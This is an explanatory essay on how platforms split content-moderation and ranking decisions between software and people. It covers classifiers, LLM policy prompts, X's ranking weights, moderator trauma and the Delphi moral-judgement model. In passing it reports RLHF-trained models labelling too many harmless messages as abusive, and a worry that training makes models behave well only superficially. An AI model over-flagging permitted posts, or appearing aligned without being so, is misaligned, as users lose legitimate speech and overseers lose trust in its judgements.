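# Human-machine shared decision-making in high-stakes content moderation and recommendation

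## How platforms decide what to remove and what to show

Content moderation means deciding whether a post or an account breaks a platform's rules and whether to remove it, label it, restrict it, report its author or leave it alone. A recommender is software that chooses and orders what each user sees. On the largest platforms, software now makes most of these decisions, while people write the rules, review some of the cases and hear some of the complaints. People disagree about whether this division is right, especially for threats, self-harm, child abuse and dangerous falsehoods, where a mistake can ruin or end a life. Applying values such as honesty and the avoidance of harm seems to require common sense and empathy, which software may lack. Some people therefore propose that humans and machines decide the most serious cases together.

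Large platforms receive too many posts for people to review them all. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, wrote in October 2023 that users post billions of items a day, more than its thousands of reviewers can look at. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for April to June 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer.

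### From upload to appeal

In a hypothetical case, a woman uploads a screenshot of a message in which her former partner threatens to kill her, with the caption "Every night for a month." The platform forbids threats of violence.

Software first compares each upload with material that the platform already knows breaks its rules. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that the company's systems act on a new item if it matches a known one or comes very close to it. This works well for memes and hoaxes that people repost thousands of times, but small differences can change what an item means. In Meta's example, a screenshot of a false health headline includes the computer's menu bar but makes the same false claim, while another image looks almost identical to the original but has two small wording changes that make the headline true. Loose matching would remove the true version,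 and strict matching would miss the screenshot. Neither would catch new material that doesn't resemble anything already known.

Next, a model called a classifier scores the post for how likely it is to break a rule. Older classifiers learn from thousands of examples that people have labelled by hand. According to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), they typically catch a specific insult but miss sarcasm or a coded phrase. A large language model (LLM), trained on large amounts of text, can instead take the written rule as its instruction, known as a policy prompt, and say whether the post breaks it and why. The platform can then change the rule by editing the text rather than relabelling thousands of examples. But running an LLM on every post is often too slow and expensive for a large platform, so Kath and colleagues describe using small,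 fast models to screen everything and an LLM for the unclear cases. The woman's post is unclear because its words are a threat, but the person posting them is the target of that threat.

At Meta, one model makes the prediction and a separate system chooses whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. Lykouris and Weng describe the common rule, which uses two thresholds. The system removes posts that score above the upper threshold, keeps those that score below the lower one, and sends the rest to a human reviewer. With thresholds of, say, 0.95 and 0.30, a post that scores 0.70 goes into the review queue. They criticize the rule because fixed thresholds don't adjust for the length of the queue or the uncertainty of the score. If the number of borderline posts doubles one day, the post waits in the queue and stays visible until someone reviews it.

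Sending a case from the machine to a person is called escalation. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, each reviewer works through a queue of posts. If the software cannot determine whether a post is bullying, the case goes to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, who can pass it on to policy specialists. Meta sometimes also gives reviewers notes on slurs, since the same word can be abuse from one speaker and self-empowerment from another. In the woman's case, a reviewer would have to notice the caption and work out who is speaking to whom.

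The reviewer's verdict also becomes a training example for the next version of the model. Lykouris and Weng point out a problem they call selective sampling, which is that people label only the posts the software sends them. If the software confidently allows a certain type of threat, then unless a user reports it, no reviewer sees it and no label corrects the mistake.

If the platform removes the post, the woman can appeal. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises that people will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. The document does not specify whether a person or an automated system decides appeals over single posts. European Union law gives users additional appeal rights.

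### False positives and false negatives

A false positive occurs when moderation acts against a permitted post, and a false negative when it fails to act against a forbidden one. Because most posts break no rule, false positives accumulate faster than people might expect.

Suppose that a platform receives 10 million posts and that 10,000 of them, one in a thousand, break a rule. A classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 9,000 posts correctly and misses 1,000. The rest, however, is 9,990,000 posts, and 1% of that is 99,900. So the classifier produces 108,900 flags, of which 9,000 are right, or about 8%. As a formula:

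P(violation given a flag) = (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.083

This classifier judges 99% of all posts correctly. A program that flagged nothing would judge 99.9% correctly, so overall accuracy is a nearly useless measure when violations are rare. For half of its flags to be right, the classifier would have to wrongly flag only about 0.09% of permitted posts, down from 1%.

Raising the threshold makes a larger share of flags correct, but the platform misses more violations. Suppose a stricter setting catches only 60% of the violations but wrongly flags just 0.05% of the other posts. That gives 6,000 correct flags and 4,995 wrong ones, so about 55% are correct, but the platform now misses 4,000 violations instead of 1,000. Someone has to choose between these settings by judging how bad a missed violation is compared with a wrongful removal, which differs between spam and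 death threats.

At the example's original rates, people could not realistically check every flag. Facebook's 60 billion monthly posts would yield about 650 million flags, or more than 43,000 a month for each of 15,000 reviewers. The rates are invented, but they would have to improve greatly to make the workload manageable.

The same arithmetic helps in judging companies' claims. Meta reported in March 2026 that, in its own early tests, AI systems for detecting adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as much violating content as people did and cut the rate of mistakes by over 60%. An outsider cannot work out what share of the flags was right without knowing how many permitted posts the systems checked and how many they wrongly flagged.

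### How a permitted post reaches a feed

If the reviewer reads the caption and leaves the woman's post up, a recommender determines whose feeds it can appear in. X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest example to study because it has published large parts of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the 2025 version of its recommender through four stages. The system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from strangers. Models rank them by predicting how the user will react. Filters, which run before and after the ranking, remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen or that carry an unsafe flag. The unsafe flag is one way moderation affects the feed. The last stage mixes in advertisements and other modules.

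The ranking stage rests on a sum:

S = Σ wₖ pₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability that this viewer will react in way k (like, reply, repost, report and so on) and wₖ is the weight of that reaction. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe estimating the probabilities as forecasting and setting the weights as a judgement by the platform. X published new weights in August 2026 that cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5. Social Media Today, a trade publication, lists other weights from X's code: 20 for copying a post's link, 1 for a repost, 0.5 for a like, −59 for muting and −234 for reporting.

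Some made-up numbers show the effect.

| Post | Chance of like | Chance of repost | Chance of reply | Score, reply weight 5 | Score, reply weight 13.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.170 | 0.255 |
| Political quarrel | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.155 | 0.368 |

With the same predictions, the photograph ranks first under the new reply weight and the quarrel ranks first under the old one. A one-in-a-thousand chance that this viewer will report the quarrel lowers its score by another 0.234, which puts it below zero at the new weight. The weights multiply predicted chances for a single viewer, not the running totals under a post, so one actual report does not cancel hundreds of actual likes.

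Platforms tend to change such weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted after the original 2023 release, so any published list soon goes out of date. The published code is also incomplete. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the 2025 code depends on models, services, label lists or settings that X left out, and the components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. X now uses its own LLM, Grok, in both moderation and ranking, but the release does not include Grok's prompts or model weights.

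### Where people already decide

The human decisions that mattered most for a given post may have been made months earlier. Policy staff wrote the rule against threats, with or without an exemption for victims who quote them. Annotators labelled the examples used to train the classifier. Someone set the upper threshold at 0.95, and someone at X gave replies a weight of 5. Each of these choices affects far more posts than a reviewer will see in a career.

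A classifier trained on human labels learns the annotators' interpretations, so those labels deserve more suspicion than they usually get. Kath and colleagues cite research in which annotators agreed only moderately on whether subtly abusive statements were harmful, and another study in which "Sorry, I cannot do it for you" seemed neutral or abusive depending on the tone of voice.

Human review of individual posts seems to be shrinking. Meta (2020) said it would extend an approach it had long used for spam to all types of violation, with automated systems reviewing content first and removing it when a violation is extremely likely. In June 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) relayed an Axios report that AI already did half of Meta's content review. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026),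 which draws on the Financial Times, says the plan is to move more than 90% of the review workload to AI by the end of the year, and only for specific content formats. Hutchinson's headline refers to staff instead of workload. Meta said in March that people would continue to write policies, train and evaluate the models, and make the most complex, high-impact decisions, which is consistent with the plan if the company counts few enough decisions as high-impact.

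### What makes a decision high-stakes

A decision is high-stakes if getting it wrong can gravely harm someone, whether the error leaves content up, removes it or reports its author. High stakes are different from difficulty, though Meta's promise to keep people on "the most nuanced, complex, and high-stakes decisions" groups them together. A system that escalates only posts that are hard to judge may send reviewers obscure jokes that matter very little, yet never show them a plain death threat, which is very serious but easy to judge.

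Every option the platform has for handling the woman's post carries a risk. Removing it takes away her warning and her appeal for help, and if the software treats her as the author of the threat, she may also lose her account. If the post stays up, her former partner may retaliate when he sees it, and a rule loose enough to allow her screenshot may also allow the same words when he posts them himself.

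Promotion brings a post to an audience its writer did not choose, perhaps thousands of strangers, some of them hostile. A recommender built on predicted reactions can select posts for the anger they provoke. *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), summarises a study that found X's feed counts outrage as interest. Li and Gao found a related effect for misinformation when they rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm and ran it on posts about the 2024 election. Because the algorithm's score is a sum, likes and reposts can make up for missing replies. Posts that link to low-credibility sites therefore gain more exposure than they would if the system also required replies or quotes. This result comes from a simulation, so it identifies a plausible mechanism but does not measure its strength in X's live feed.

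Reporting a threat to the police is the hardest of these actions to reverse. It might save the woman's life, but it might also send officers to the wrong address, because the threat was posted from her account. The platform can restore a post it removed by mistake, but it can't undo an arrest. If it doesn't report the threat, the only organisation that saw it in time will have done nothing about it.

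People hold four competing views on who should make decisions like these. Some think machines can apply human values to content, given clear rules and enough testing, and will do so more consistently than overworked reviewers. Others think people must judge honesty and harm, because this takes an understanding of people and their circumstances that software lacks. Supporters of shared decisions would let software settle the clear, low-risk cases and send people those where it is likely to be wrong or where an error would be grave. Their critics argue that adding a reviewer is not enough, because one who lacks the time, information or authority to overrule the machine changes very little.

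## The view that machines can apply human values to content

People who favour automated moderation usually start from the written rule. They argue that a platform's staff have already decided what counts as harassment or a threat, so the machine only has to sort posts as a careful person with the same rule would, without feeling anything about them. Dave Willner, who worked on trust and safety policy for OpenAI, supports using LLMs for this. Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?* points out that OpenAI also wants to sell its models for moderation. Much of the evidence for the view comes from companies that build or use such systems.

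### Labels, policy prompts and reasoning

The older way to put a value into a moderation system is to train a classifier on human labels. For each labelled post the model gives a score p between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 if the annotator marked a violation and 0 if not. For a post marked as a violation, the penalty is about 0.36 for a score of 0.7 and about 2.30 for a score of 0.1. Suppose ten annotators judge the same joke and seven call it harassment. The score with the lowest total penalty is 0.7, so the classifier learns how annotators tend to vote on jokes like that one. OpenAI stresses in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that such a classifier is never given the policy. It infers the rule from what the violating examples share and how they differ from the permitted ones.

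With a policy prompt, the platform instead states the value in words. *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (OpenAI, 2023) describes how to develop one with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Policy experts write a rule and label a small "golden set" of examples. GPT-4 labels the same examples without access to the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model to explain its labels, clarify any ambiguity in the rule and run the test again. A disagreement can therefore expose a badly written rule as well as a bad model. Once the experts are satisfied, they can use GPT-4's labels to train a much smaller model that is cheap enough to run at scale. The platform then relies again on a classifier that does not receive the policy as input.

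The most recent method uses a model that reasons over the policy before it answers. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard for anyone to download and modify. It takes a policy and a post, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A gaming forum could give it a rule about posts that discuss cheating. The model follows the design of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained on labelling tasks by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements. The method still relies on human labels, but they teach the model how to apply policies in general, so a platform can supply a new policy without retraining the model.

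In one of OpenAI's tests, each model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it matched the experts' labels on all of them. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives 46.3% for the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard and 32.5% for the general model that OpenAI trained further to make it, so the extra training clearly helped. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. These scores look low partly because the scoring is strict. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven independent policies would get all seven right only 48% of the time.

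OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. Reasoning also uses a lot of computing power, with safety reasoning accounting for as much as 16% of the computing used in some of OpenAI's launches. The written reasoning helps a developer check a verdict, but OpenAI warns that it can include invented material, even language that doesn't reflect the policy.

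### Helpful, honest and harmless

A model can't apply a rule against demeaning posts unless it understands "demeaning" roughly as people do. Part of that understanding comes from how companies train AI assistants. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed that an assistant at the AI company Anthropic should be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant should make a clear attempt at the task and ask for details it needs. An honest assistant should give accurate information, admit the limits of its abilities and be calibrated, so that it is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. A harmless assistant should avoid offensive or discriminatory language and refuse to help with dangerous acts.

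These aims are vague, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge, but they give people something to compare. A person sees two responses to the same request and picks the better one. From many such choices, a preference model learns to give each response a score r. In the usual form:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Developers then train the assistant to produce responses that score highly. They can use people's comparisons instead of writing a complete definition of harm.

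Askell and colleagues found that learning from preferences worked much better than imitating good examples when answers could range from worse to better, but made little difference on yes-or-no questions, including whether an action was morally acceptable. Deciding whether to remove a post is closer to a yes-or-no question, so moderation may gain less from this kind of training than chat does. Another of their results is more encouraging for the view. When they placed 14 invented conversations before a user's request, the model often avoided harmful behaviour, even though none of the conversations showed an assistant refusing to do something dangerous. The model had apparently learned something about harm from ordinary text.

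Honesty was harder to improve. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) says its improvements in honesty address only a small part of the problem, and raises the worry that the training made models behave well only superficially.

The three aims concern what an assistant writes, but training for them can also affect how it judges other people's posts. Kath and colleagues cite research in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, both trained on human feedback to be cautious, labelled too many messages as abusive, while models without that training, such as Flan-T5, labelled too few. These models are now old, but a developer who turns a polite assistant into a moderator should still check whether it labels too many posts as abusive.

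### Changing one clause of a harassment rule

A made-up example shows how much can depend on the wording of a policy prompt. Suppose that a town's online forum has this rule:

> A post breaks this rule if it insults a private person whom readers can identify. Users may criticise how someone does their job.

A user writes, "Everyone, a big round of applause for Dan at the Elm Street bakery. Forty minutes for one coffee."

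A capable model might reason that the applause is sarcastic, that readers can identify Dan and that the post mocks him. It would still permit the post because the complaint is about slow service, and service is part of his job.

Then a similar post leads dozens of strangers to send abusive messages to a shop assistant, and the forum extends the second sentence of its rule: "Users may criticise how someone does their job, unless they invite others to join in." Dan's critic addressed "everyone" and asked for applause. The model can now classify this as an invitation, and therefore a violation, although neither the post nor the model has changed.

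The user could fairly reply that a round of applause is a figure of speech. If the forum agrees, it can define an invitation as asking readers to contact, tag or visit the person. This makes the post about the coffee acceptable again but still rules out "Go and tell Dan what you think of him". With a classifier trained on labels, the forum would need new examples of both kinds, and the model might still not learn the right distinction.

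OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends dividing a policy into instructions, definitions, criteria and borderline examples. It advises against words such as "generally" and suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person. The forum could also test its new clause on old posts before adopting it, to see how many ordinary complaints it would remove. But it can't keep adding exceptions, because in early tests the model did best with policies of 400 to 600 tokens, or a few hundred words, and adding more policies to the same prompt made it slightly less accurate.

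### Consistency, speed and languages

Two moderators could easily disagree about Dan's applause. OpenAI argued in 2023 that people interpret detailed policies differently and that some take longer than others to adapt to changes, while a model can follow the updated policy immediately. Kath and colleagues report that capable LLMs are often more consistent than crowd workers, though not always more accurate. They also cite a study in which the same model judged the same sentence differently when researchers reworded the prompt, so this consistency depends on keeping the prompt the same.

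Consistency also makes mistakes bigger. A reviewer who misunderstands the clause about invitations misjudges some posts in one queue, but a model that misunderstands it could remove every such post on the platform. Supporters can answer that a mistake repeated a million times is easier to notice than a million different ones, and that one edit may fix it everywhere.

OpenAI claimed that its method cut the time needed to develop and revise a policy from months to hours. This matters most when a new danger spreads quickly. If teenagers start daring each other to take too much of a medicine, the craze may be over before a platform has gathered thousands of labelled examples, but the platform could write a policy prompt the same day. One of the ready-made policies in OpenAI's guide forbids encouraging teenagers to try such dares but allows news reports and advice about what to do after an overdose.

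Automation can also reach people whose languages few reviewers speak. Meta (2026) claims that its newer systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier systems covered about 80 languages. It does not report accuracy for each language. In OpenAI's technical report, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 85.3% in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba on a general knowledge test at its highest reasoning setting. The test did not involve moderation, but a model that understands Yoruba less well will probably also judge Yoruba posts less well. Supporters could reply that a platform without Yoruba-speaking reviewers has no better option.

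Human reviewers are also a weaker standard of comparison than they may seem. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* describes moderators who often have about 10 to 30 seconds per decision and sometimes make thousands of decisions in a shift. At 10 seconds each, a moderator would make 2,880 decisions in an eight-hour shift without a break. Someone working at that speed could easily miss the caption on the screenshot the threatened woman posted.

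Not all reviewers work so fast. TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions* cites Meta's figure of just over two million posts a day across its moderation sites in 2023. With about 15,000 reviewers, that is roughly 130 posts each, which would allow several minutes per post. The argument from haste therefore applies to some queues more than others. Companies could also address haste by hiring more reviewers and giving them more time.

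### The injuries of moderators

Supporters of automation also point to the psychological harm that the work does to human moderators. Between 2019 and 2023, moderators in Nairobi reviewed Facebook posts for Sama, an outsourcing company, and watched videos of murder, suicide and the sexual abuse of children. In December 2024 a law firm filed medical reports on them with Kenya's labour court. According to *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024), 144 of the 185 people in the legal claim volunteered for assessment by Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital. He classed 81% of those he assessed as having severe post-traumatic stress disorder.

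The volunteers may have been more ill than the other claimants, and all of them were suing. Even if none of the 41 people Kanyanya didn't assess had severe PTSD, though, the share among all the claimants would still be about 63%. The reported results include no comparison group, so they can't show how much of the illness came from the work. But The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety* quotes an affidavit in which Kanyanya stated that many were still in a "precarious emotional state" about a year after they had stopped moderating.

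The legal case is still open. The moderators want $1.6 billion in compensation, the Associated Press reported in *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Sama says it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support. Meta says it requires contractors to pay above the industry standard and provide trained support on site. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in 2024 that Meta could face proceedings in the country. The case was before the labour court again on 19 October 2026, and Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) notes that the claims have not yet been established. In November, the human rights organisation The Oversight Lab demanded compensation for the workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing, Ngugi (2026) reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators'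 Mental Health*.

Doctors have also seen such injuries outside Kenya. In *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*, Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024) describe a case of PTSD at a hospital in Barcelona and name the psychological impact of moderation as one reason to automate it. If software can recognise a video of a beheading, the argument goes, nobody should have to watch it before the platform removes it. Repetitive reviews of graphic content are among the tasks Meta wants to give to AI.

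This argument is strongest for material that is both horrifying and easy to recognise. It gives no reason to automate decisions about content that is unlikely to traumatise anyone, such as a sarcastic comment about slow coffee. Platforms can also make human review less harmful. Meta told Stockwell's outlet, CNN, that its moderators can blur images or view them in black and white. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of protection.

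Automation also does not end the exposure altogether, because someone has to label pictures of torture to train a classifier to detect it. A policy prompt has the advantage of needing far fewer examples. Workers may also lose their income. After Sama stopped moderating for Meta, it continued to label data for Meta's AI. In April 2026 it announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi because Meta was ending a major contract.

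### Applying a rule and judging harm

A model can find that Dan's critic broke the amended rule only if it understands what it means to invite others to join in. Whoever decides that the forum should forbid such invitations has to weigh Dan's distress against his customers' freedom to complain. Many supporters claim only that machines can apply the rule. Developers can test this claim by comparing a model's verdicts with those of the people who wrote the policy.

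In 2023, OpenAI contrasted its use of platform policies with Constitutional AI, a training method that, in OpenAI's description, relies mainly on the model's own judgement of what is safe. Meta similarly describes AI as a way to apply human judgement more consistently, and it promises that people will have a key role in certain decisions, including reports to the police.

A bolder claim is that a machine can judge what is harmful where no rule exists or where the rule gives a bad answer. The result with the 14 invented conversations offers some support for this claim, and researchers tested it more directly with Delphi, a model trained on people's moral judgments of everyday situations. In 2023 OpenAI was also exploring whether models could find unfamiliar kinds of harmful content from a general description of harm. Its staff could then use the findings to write new policies.

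The difficulty with the bolder claim is that people don't agree on the right answers. Askell and colleagues write that what counts as harmful varies between people, cultures and situations. They also argue that a single AI very probably can't be fully aligned with any two people, since their values will conflict somewhere. In their example, a system can't help one person build a bomb without harming the bomb's intended victims. A platform has the same problem whenever one user's post hurts another user. Askell and colleagues conclude that whoever deploys a system has to take responsibility for how these values are defined.

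In practice the two claims overlap, because rules contain words such as "insult" and "threat" that nobody can apply without some idea of harm. The woman's screenshot needs both kinds of judgement. If the platform's rule exempts people who quote threats against themselves, a model can apply it by working out from the caption that she is the target. But neither the rule nor the post shows whether her former partner will see the post and come to her house. Someone who believes that machines can apply rules can consistently want a person to assess that risk.

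### Past mistakes in the training data

Critics object that a system trained on past decisions will repeat past mistakes, and they are right about classifiers trained on labels. If annotators too often marked posts that mention a minority group as abusive, the classifier is penalized less during training if it does the same, and it will look accurate when its developers test it against those annotators' labels. Kath and colleagues cite evidence of this pattern in toxicity classifiers, which commonly flag harmless statements that mention minority groups and miss abuse that is only implied.

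Supporters can answer that such a bias is easier to find and correct in software than in a workforce. An auditor can take a thousand harmless sentences, change only the name of the group and compare the classifier's scores. Human reviewers given the same test would soon notice its purpose. Developers can then retrain the classifier on better examples. Kath and colleagues describe a dataset of 274,000 machine-written statements, both toxic and harmless, balanced across demographic groups. Training on it substantially improved detection, particularly of implied abuse.

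A policy prompt goes further, because the platform can write its own rule, such as that naming a group is not an insult, instead of deriving one from old decisions. However, the LLM that applies the rule still learned from human text, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that this training can introduce unwanted biases. The golden set may not reveal them, because it exposes a mistake only when the model and the experts disagree. If both mistake a friendly expression in some dialect for an insult, their agreement counts as a success, and the error will probably persist until someone who speaks the dialect complains.

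## The view that honesty and harm need human judgement

Someone who speaks the dialect can correct that mistake because she knows how people use the expression. Those who want humans to judge honesty and harm think moderation depends on this kind of knowledge far more often than written rules suggest. They can accept that software sorts most posts well enough, but they worry about posts whose words leave out what matters most, such as what the writer believes, who will read the post and what those readers will do.

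### Honesty

Judging honesty means judging a person's beliefs and aims as well as the facts, because a dishonest writer tries to make readers believe something the writer doesn't believe.

Suppose a man finds an old notice about contaminated tap water, mistakes it for a new one and posts a warning to his whole street. The warning is false, but he believes it.

A true post can mislead. Suppose a clinic vaccinates 20,000 people in their eighties. If 10% of people that age die each year, about 38 of the 20,000 will die in any given week, with or without the vaccine. A post saying "38 people died within a week of their jab at this clinic" may then be accurate, yet many readers will conclude that the vaccine killed them.

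Satire makes deliberately false claims that the writer expects readers to recognise as jokes. For example, a comic website might report that the council will charge residents for breathing. If someone crops out the website's name and posts the headline as news, the same words become deceptive.

How much of this a platform has to work out depends on what it plans to do. To put a correction on the warning about the water, it only needs to know that the notice is old. X's Community Notes, where users write corrections and rate each other's, can also work without establishing anyone's motives. But to suspend the man for spreading lies, the platform needs to know what he believed. A fact-check finds nothing wrong with the post about the clinic, so there the platform has to predict what readers will infer from it.

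A human reviewer can't see into the man's mind either. She would have to rely on evidence that software can also use, such as his earlier posts and whether he deleted the warning when a neighbour corrected him. Her advantage is that she has made honest mistakes herself and knows what they look like. She could also ask him, though a reviewer working through a queue probably won't.

### Harm

The harm a word does depends on who says it and to whom. "Queer" can be an attack ("No queers in this pub"), a quotation ("He shouted 'queer' at me from a van") or a word that people have reclaimed ("Queer book club, Tuesdays at seven"). A capable model can probably distinguish these three by their wording. The comment "Look what the queers are up to now" under a photograph of a party is harder to classify, because it is teasing if it comes from a friend who was there and menacing if it comes from a stranger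 who has commented on every photograph the hosts have posted for a month.

People find such labels difficult too. In *Ethical scaling for content moderation*, Udupa, Maronikolakis and Wisiorek (2023) draw on the collaborative project AI4Dignity to describe the ambiguities of labelling hateful text. They conclude that the machine learning methods then in use had severe limitations in keeping up with hateful language. But if careful human labellers find posts ambiguous, replacing the machine with a person will not remove the ambiguity.

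Harm also depends on a comment's consequences. Suppose the woman who posted her former partner's threat has moved to a new flat and told almost nobody where it is. He comments "Love the new curtains" under a photograph of her dog. The comment contains no insult or threat, but she learns from it that he has been outside her window.

### Common sense and three kinds of empathy

Common sense is the unstated knowledge of how the world and people work. A reader needs it to see what is wrong with the comment about the curtains. The reader has to know that people can see curtains from the street, and that someone who flees a violent man doesn't usually give him her address. No moderation policy would list these facts. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, give a physical example. To judge whether it is all right to ask a child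 to touch an electric socket with a coin, you have to know that touching a live wire is dangerous.

However, common sense doesn't help a reviewer who lacks the relevant facts. A reviewer who saw only the comment and the dog would let the comment through. Software that could also read the earlier threat might do better, but how well current systems use such context needs to be tested.

Empathy covers at least three abilities: recognising what someone feels, predicting what would hurt them, and caring whether they are hurt. Moderation decisions differ in which of these they need. Removing an advertisement for fake watches needs none. If a teenager writes, "Gave my guitar to my brother, he'll look after it better than me," the platform has to recognise possible despair before it can offer help. Most harassment rules require someone to predict hurt, as in the case of Dan and the slow coffee,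 where the forum had to consider how he would take the mockery.

The role of caring is less clear. A smoke alarm protects people without caring about them, and a judge can reach a correct verdict whatever they feel. But a person who cares is more likely to recheck a decision, or to tell the policy staff that their rule has produced a cruel result. A platform could instruct a model to flag cruel results, which would require the first two abilities but not caring.

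Caring also has drawbacks. People tend to feel more for those who resemble them, and a reviewer who feels for the victims in the videos she watches may be more vulnerable to the kind of injury that doctors found among the Nairobi moderators. The remaining argument for caring is that a person in serious trouble is owed a judge who is able to care, and accuracy tests can't settle whether that is true.

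### The Delphi experiment

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle put a system called Delphi online. Visitors typed in a situation and received a short moral verdict. Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, took a language model already trained on common-sense questions and trained it further on 1.7 million moral judgements of everyday situations. The judgements came mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Much of the material came from Reddit, especially a forum where users describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The total includes many reworded items. For example, the researchers generated "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" from "it is kind to protect the feelings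 of others", and made disagreement the right answer.

They then tested Delphi on examples it had not seen. Three crowdworkers voted on whether each answer was plausible. Delphi scored 92.8%, while OpenAI's GPT-3, a general language model of the time, scored 60.2%. When the researchers gave Delphi a small number of hate speech examples, it also detected hate speech better than similar models that had not been trained on moral judgements.

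Delphi's lead over general models is less impressive than it looks. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8% when the researchers put examples in its prompt. Jiang and colleagues (2025) report 79.5% for GPT-4, its more capable successor, without examples. If a few examples helped the older model that much, part of Delphi's advantage probably came from familiarity with how this dataset's answers are worded and sorted. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the comparison is weak evidence about today's models.

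The public soon found mistakes that were not apparent from the headline score. According to the Carnegie Council, an ethics organisation, visitors could easily prod Delphi into racist, sexist or pro-genocidal answers. Delphi also judged that spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children was okay, but that spending $15 billion was wasteful. Within days the website had a disclaimer, and soon afterwards visitors had to accept terms and conditions before asking anything. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reported the researchers' admission that Delphi struggled with unlawful acts, such as running a red light, which an emergency might excuse but being in a hurry never should.

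The researchers tested Delphi for bias by combining 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to agree with 1.3% of the 8,094 sentences, and with 6.07% of those about social and economic status. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall failure rate fell to about 0.2%. Delphi may therefore have treated some of the original sentences as descriptions of how the world treats poor people. It also rated eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there consider it unclean.

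Talat, Blix and colleagues responded within weeks with *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), which objected to the whole project of automating moral judgement. They developed the argument in the peer-reviewed *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). They assume that the developers trained Delphi the way moderation classifiers are trained, by penalising disagreement with annotators. If so, the model's answers at best match what a poll of the same people would have found at the time.

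Polls work very well for some questions. Talat and colleagues recall a contest in which the average guess of an ox's weight came very close to the true weight. There is no comparable measurement for checking an average moral judgement. In parts of Europe most people hold hostile views of Roma, and a model that learned from them could reproduce the hostility. Attitudes to slavery and homosexuality changed because some people argued with the majority, and a model that repeats the majority's judgements does not contribute to such arguments.

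They also ask who is accountable for the verdicts. A crowdworker can defend her own judgement of a quarrel on Reddit, but she can't control how Delphi later uses it, and Delphi can't defend its verdicts. They call such systems "unsafe at any accuracy" and point instead to the seat belt, which protects people without any understanding of ethics.

They overstate one of their arguments, that a system which outputs moral judgements is always prescriptive, even if its makers only want to describe opinion. A prediction of what American crowdworkers would say can be purely descriptive as long as everyone treats it that way. It becomes prescriptive when someone acts on it. Platforms act on their models' outputs, so the objection applies more strongly to a moderation system built like Delphi than to Delphi as an experiment. It applies less to a model with a policy prompt, because identifiable people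 wrote the policy and can defend it.

In 2025 Jiang and colleagues described Delphi as predicting the judgements of US participants, a more modest claim than their earlier one that it reasoned about moral judgements. They wrote that it was certainly not ready to be an authority on everyday ethical decisions, and left theorists and society to debate whether any successor should give moral advice.

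Jiang and colleagues answer the charge of bias with an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls proposed studying many people's judgements to find the patterns in them. He later added that principles of justice must correct prejudiced judgements, and that firm judgements can also lead us to revise a principle. Jiang and colleagues tried two such corrections. They collected 78,131 questions that the public had put to Delphi, many about race, gender and other identities, had annotators correct the wrong answers, and retrained the model. Its failure rate on the human rights sentences fell from 1.3% to 0.7%.

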